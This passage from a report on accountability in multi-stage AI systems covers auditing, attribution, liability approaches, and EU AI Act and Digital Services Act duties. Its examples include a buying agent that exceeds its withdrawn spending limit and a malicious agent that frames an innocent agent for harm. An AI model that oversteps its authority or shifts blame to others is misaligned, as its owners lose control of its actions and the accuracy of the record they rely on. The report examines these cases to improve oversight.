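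Across the 58 documents, the audits assess 33 qualities. Only three are specific to integration, and each of those appears in about a tenth of the documents or fewer. Compatibility means the connections between parts work, for example because the software versions match. Completeness means a process has everything it needs, such as patient data for every category that a model uses. Oversight means it is clear who can make or overrule a decision. Only an oversight check is likely to catch the health assistant's bonus for company pages, since the auditor would have to find out who was entitled to set it.

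Audits most often assess technical performance, which often means the performance of the model. One audit of systems for classifying melanoma reported only model-level figures, such as the share of true cases the model detected. Davis and colleagues also cite a count by Rismani and colleagues (2025), who found that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

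In aerospace, by contrast, integration audits date from the 1960s and are mandatory for all aircraft. The auditors must be independent outsiders, follow a standard or certification framework, and test for each fault at the level where it occurs. They must therefore test the whole system to find faults that cannot be found by testing one part on its own, such as one part handing over to the next in the wrong order, an added component reducing a safety margin, or a warning not reaching the people who need it.

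Most AI audits do not meet the first two conditions. Nearly 75% are internal, more than half of the documents do not identify the auditor, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard. Davis and colleagues consider the third condition met, but mainly because they selected documents about more than the model. The melanoma audit met that selection criterion but still tested only a model.

Strict rules don't guarantee adequate review either. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to control software that Boeing updated and deployed without adequate review, and partly to pilots' lack of training in countering its errors. If auditors can miss a late change in aerospace, they can more easily miss one in a feed whose owner keeps changing the weights.

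Auditors may also lack access to parts of a system. When two researchers audited AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, they found that outside partners had supplied some of the data and models, which limited what either the company or its auditors could examine. The auditors with the most access are often the least independent. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list the access that auditors typically have: internal teams can see everything, trusted third parties have partial access, regulators have partial or full access, and outside researchers and users see only inputs and outputs.

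One response is to make internal audits more rigorous. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework with five steps: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Auditors inside the company carry out these steps before launch and document each one. In the health assistant's case, they could, unlike outsiders, find out who approved the weight of 0.5 on clicks. But the company can ignore its own auditors, so Kun's third element, the sanction, is missing unless someone with power over the company can read their records.

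### Who caused an outcome and who authorised it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes two meanings of responsibility. Causal attribution identifies the agent whose action produced the outcome, while principal attribution identifies the person or organisation that authorised the action.

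In one example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Causal attribution is easy because the buying agent closed the deal, but principal attribution is harder because the company had authorised the agent and then withdrawn its permission to spend that much. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents check their authority again before every privileged action.

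Principal attribution fails when several people share one account, when an agent works for many people without recording who requested each task, or when nobody has linked the agent to an accountable owner. Reid and colleagues think existing technology can fix these gaps. The same fix would work for configuration settings. If the health assistant's configuration file recorded who added the bonus, when and why, an auditor could still name that person after the company deleted the rule.

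Causal attribution can also fail because the record is incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to identify even in a complete record, or because there is no decisive step. Reid and colleagues treat the first two as problems that better record-keeping would solve. That seems too optimistic about the second, since the methods Chen and colleagues tested usually missed the labelled step even with full traces.

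### When no single step is at fault

Reid and colleagues call the third case diffuse causation, in which harm comes from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions. For example, the health assistant might pass a warning through three stages that each rewrite it.

1. The official leaflet says: "Do not combine these without asking a doctor. Risk of kidney damage."
2. The first stage writes: "Ask a doctor before combining these, as kidney problems are possible."
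3. The second stage writes: "It is a good idea to ask a doctor first, as there can be side effects."
4. The third stage writes: "You may want to mention it to your doctor."

Each stage could pass a test that allows some shortening and a friendlier tone. An auditor who compares each stage's output with its input finds three small changes, but comparing the final answer with the leaflet shows that the kidney warning is missing.

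The effect is stronger when many agents act at once. In another example from the framework, shopping agents that work for different people all notice the same price cut and switch to the same seller. If 1,000 agents switch and the seller's systems fail at 600, no single agent made a difference, because the systems would also have failed with 999. By Chockler and Halpern's rule, each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/401, because 400 other agents would have to not switch before its choice decided the outcome. This result is correct, but a regulator can't use it to identify anyone to sanction.

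Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can only be attributed to the whole set of agents. Remedies such as a compulsory delay before each transaction, or an automatic pause when too many agents do the same thing, therefore apply to the whole set too. Reid and colleagues also suggest assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding a decisive step afterwards. In the health assistant, one named person could be accountable for whether medical warnings are kept through every stage.

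The framework draws on existing research and conversations with industry, and includes no experiments that measure how common diffuse causation is. Companies said in those conversations that they rarely connect agents across business functions on purpose. The examples with many agents are therefore mostly about the near future, but pipelines that rewrite text several times already exist.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

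The simplest rule is to judge only outcomes and hold the company that deploys the system responsible. The deployer chose the parts, decided how to combine them and can test the result. A user who took a dangerous combination of drugs would not have to work out which stage was at fault. The rule also works when several stages contribute to the harm, because nobody has to find a decisive step. And a company can't reduce its responsibility by rewriting an agent's job description.

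The main objection is that deployers may have little control over the parts they rent. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, a financial start-up in Argentina that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form. A defender of the rule can reply that deployers should choose suppliers with better terms, and that strict liability gives them a reason to. That reply works only if there are enough suppliers. The rule also does nothing about harm that nobody notices, or about a deployer that measures the wrong outcome, such as clicks.

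Others would certify each component and hold its supplier responsible. Suppliers know how they trained a model, and a single model can be used in millions of products, so one good test could replace many worse ones. But Dwork and colleagues proved that stages that are each fair can form an unfair pipeline, and Wu and colleagues showed with car detection that a more accurate component can make the next one worse. Certification also requires a standard. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, on quality management.

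Certifying a component is easier to defend if the certificate lists what the component may be combined with, as the guarantee for robust selection does. The certificate would not apply to any other combination.

The third approach is to require records for tracing responsibility afterwards. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) call this *Decision Provenance*. Companies would record how data moves within systems, between systems and from one company to another, and which decisions and actions it leads to. The best argument for this approach is that the other two depend on such records. A deployer that has paid for harm can recover the money from a supplier only if it can show where the fault arose, and a certifier has to know how customers actually use a component.

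Records cost money, may contain personal data or trade secrets, and often cover only what happens inside one company. Reid and colleagues point out that different organisations' logs can't be joined without shared identities for the agents. They recommend that each participant sign its own part of a shared log. A signature commits the signer to that version of events, though it doesn't prove that an action happened.

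Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, developed this idea for groups of robots and language models. Every message carries its author's signature, cites the earlier messages it acts on and goes into a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After an accident, the method first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then reruns the events without each remaining candidate and gives each participant a degree of responsibility based on Chockler and Halpern's rule. The report keeps four findings separate, as the law of negligence does:

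- **duty:** what the participant was obliged to do
- **breach:** whether it failed to do so
- **causation:** whether the failure made a difference
- **harm:** what the outcome cost

An auditor can then report that the health assistant's checking agent failed to compare the answer with the leaflet, but that the failure had no effect because a later filter removed the answer. An auditor using a method that identifies only a single culprit could not report this.

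Separating breach from causation also guards against a malicious agent shifting blame to an innocent one. The malicious agent can make a harmful command conditional on receiving a certain message from the innocent agent. An ordinary repair test would then make the innocent agent look responsible, because removing its message would have prevented the harm. Du and Chen therefore find an agent culpable only if it breached a registered duty, and they prove that an agent that follows its rules is never found culpable.

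The proofs assume that all influence passes through the recorded messages, that nobody steals a signing key and that the system can be rerun exactly. With a rented model, reruns give only statistical evidence. In tests on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, the method's error in assigning responsibility was about a third of the baseline's. The responsibility it assigns still depends on who wrote the duties. If nobody gave the generator a duty to include kidney warnings, leaving one out is not a breach.

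Holding the deployer responsible looks like the best default for compensating people, because the victim doesn't have to solve a technical problem that experts often get wrong. But it does little to repair the system unless the deployer also has records from its suppliers. Certifying parts without testing the whole system has the least support in the experiments and proofs.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

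The AI Act combines elements of all three approaches. It gives separate duties to companies that provide general-purpose models, companies that provide AI systems, and deployers. The strictest rules for systems apply only to high-risk uses, such as screening job applications.

The duties of model providers have applied since August 2025. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, a provider must keep documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. *Annex XII* on the same site covers a second set of documents, which the provider must give to companies that build the model into their own systems. These duties apply to an individual stage only if it is a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies or fine-tunes such a model does not automatically take on all of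 its provider's duties. A company that only writes a prompt for a rented model is even less likely to take them on.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, design it for human oversight and make it log events automatically. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties apply to the system as a whole, so an employer could have logs of every rejected application and still not know which weight in a rented reranker caused the rejections.

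Article 25 covers the chain of suppliers, and the European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the amended text. If a company turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then cooperate, which includes, where relevant, handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a supplier may be able to avoid them with a sentence in its terms of use.

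Paragraph 4 of the article reaches furthest into a multi-stage system, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with every company that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The only exception is for free and open-source parts other than general-purpose models. *Recital 88*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows that the requirement also covers firms that help with training, retraining and testing. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, notes that real value chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act, which may be why this broad wording is useful.

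The article does not list objectives among the things a supplier must disclose. An employer that rents a reranker would therefore benefit from an agreement that states what the training labels rewarded, how the scores are combined, and which thresholds apply by default.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The logging duty was also postponed to these dates, although Du and Chen describe it as already in force. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the duties for general-purpose models were not postponed.

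The same regulation strengthened Article 25 so that breaches of the duties to cooperate and to have written agreements can now lead to fines, which under the Act can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. But a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether replacing one stage of a pipeline counts as a significant design change, even if that stage strongly affects the results.

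### What the Digital Services Act requires

Feeds such as X's fall mainly under the EU's Digital Services Act. The first duty in the table applies to all but the smallest online platforms, and the others apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty | What the company must do | How far it reaches into the system |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 27) | Explain in its terms which criteria matter most for recommendations, and why | Ranking criteria in general terms, without the weights |
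| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Assess at least once a year how its services, including recommender and moderation systems, contribute to risks for society | Whole recommender and moderation systems |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | Pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it meets its duties | Any stage the auditors need to examine to check compliance |
| Explanations to regulators (Article 40) | Explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms on request | Any stage |
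| Researcher access (Article 40) | Give approved researchers data for studying those risks | Any stage, if the study needs the data |

Public disclosure therefore helps least in finding a faulty stage. X could truthfully say that it considers predicted likes and replies, whatever weights it gives them. Regulators and approved researchers can go further, for example by requesting the information missing from X's published code.

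Some systems fall under both laws. If an AI system is part of a very large platform, the amending regulation says that the starting point for judging it is the platform's risk assessment, countermeasures and audits under the Digital Services Act. This seems to apply to Grok's labels in X's feed. A regulator would begin with X's own account of the risks and could easily miss a stage that X left out, although the AI Office can still investigate it.

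On 5 December 2025, the European Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act, ordering X to pay 120 million euros for three breaches. It found that X's blue checkmark misled users, because anyone could pay for it without X meaningfully verifying who they were. It also found that X kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. These last two breaches made it harder for outsiders to investigate what the platform shows people. The decision did not rule on whether the feed's weights favoured the wrong posts.

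The health assistant would probably fall outside most of these rules. It doesn't publish users' posts, so it is not an online platform, and it is not high-risk unless its intended purpose makes it a medical device. The rented generator would then be the only stage covered by a duty, because its supplier owes the company documentation. Neither law would require the company to explain the bonus, the cutoff, the weight on clicks or the 120-word limit, all of which it wrote itself.
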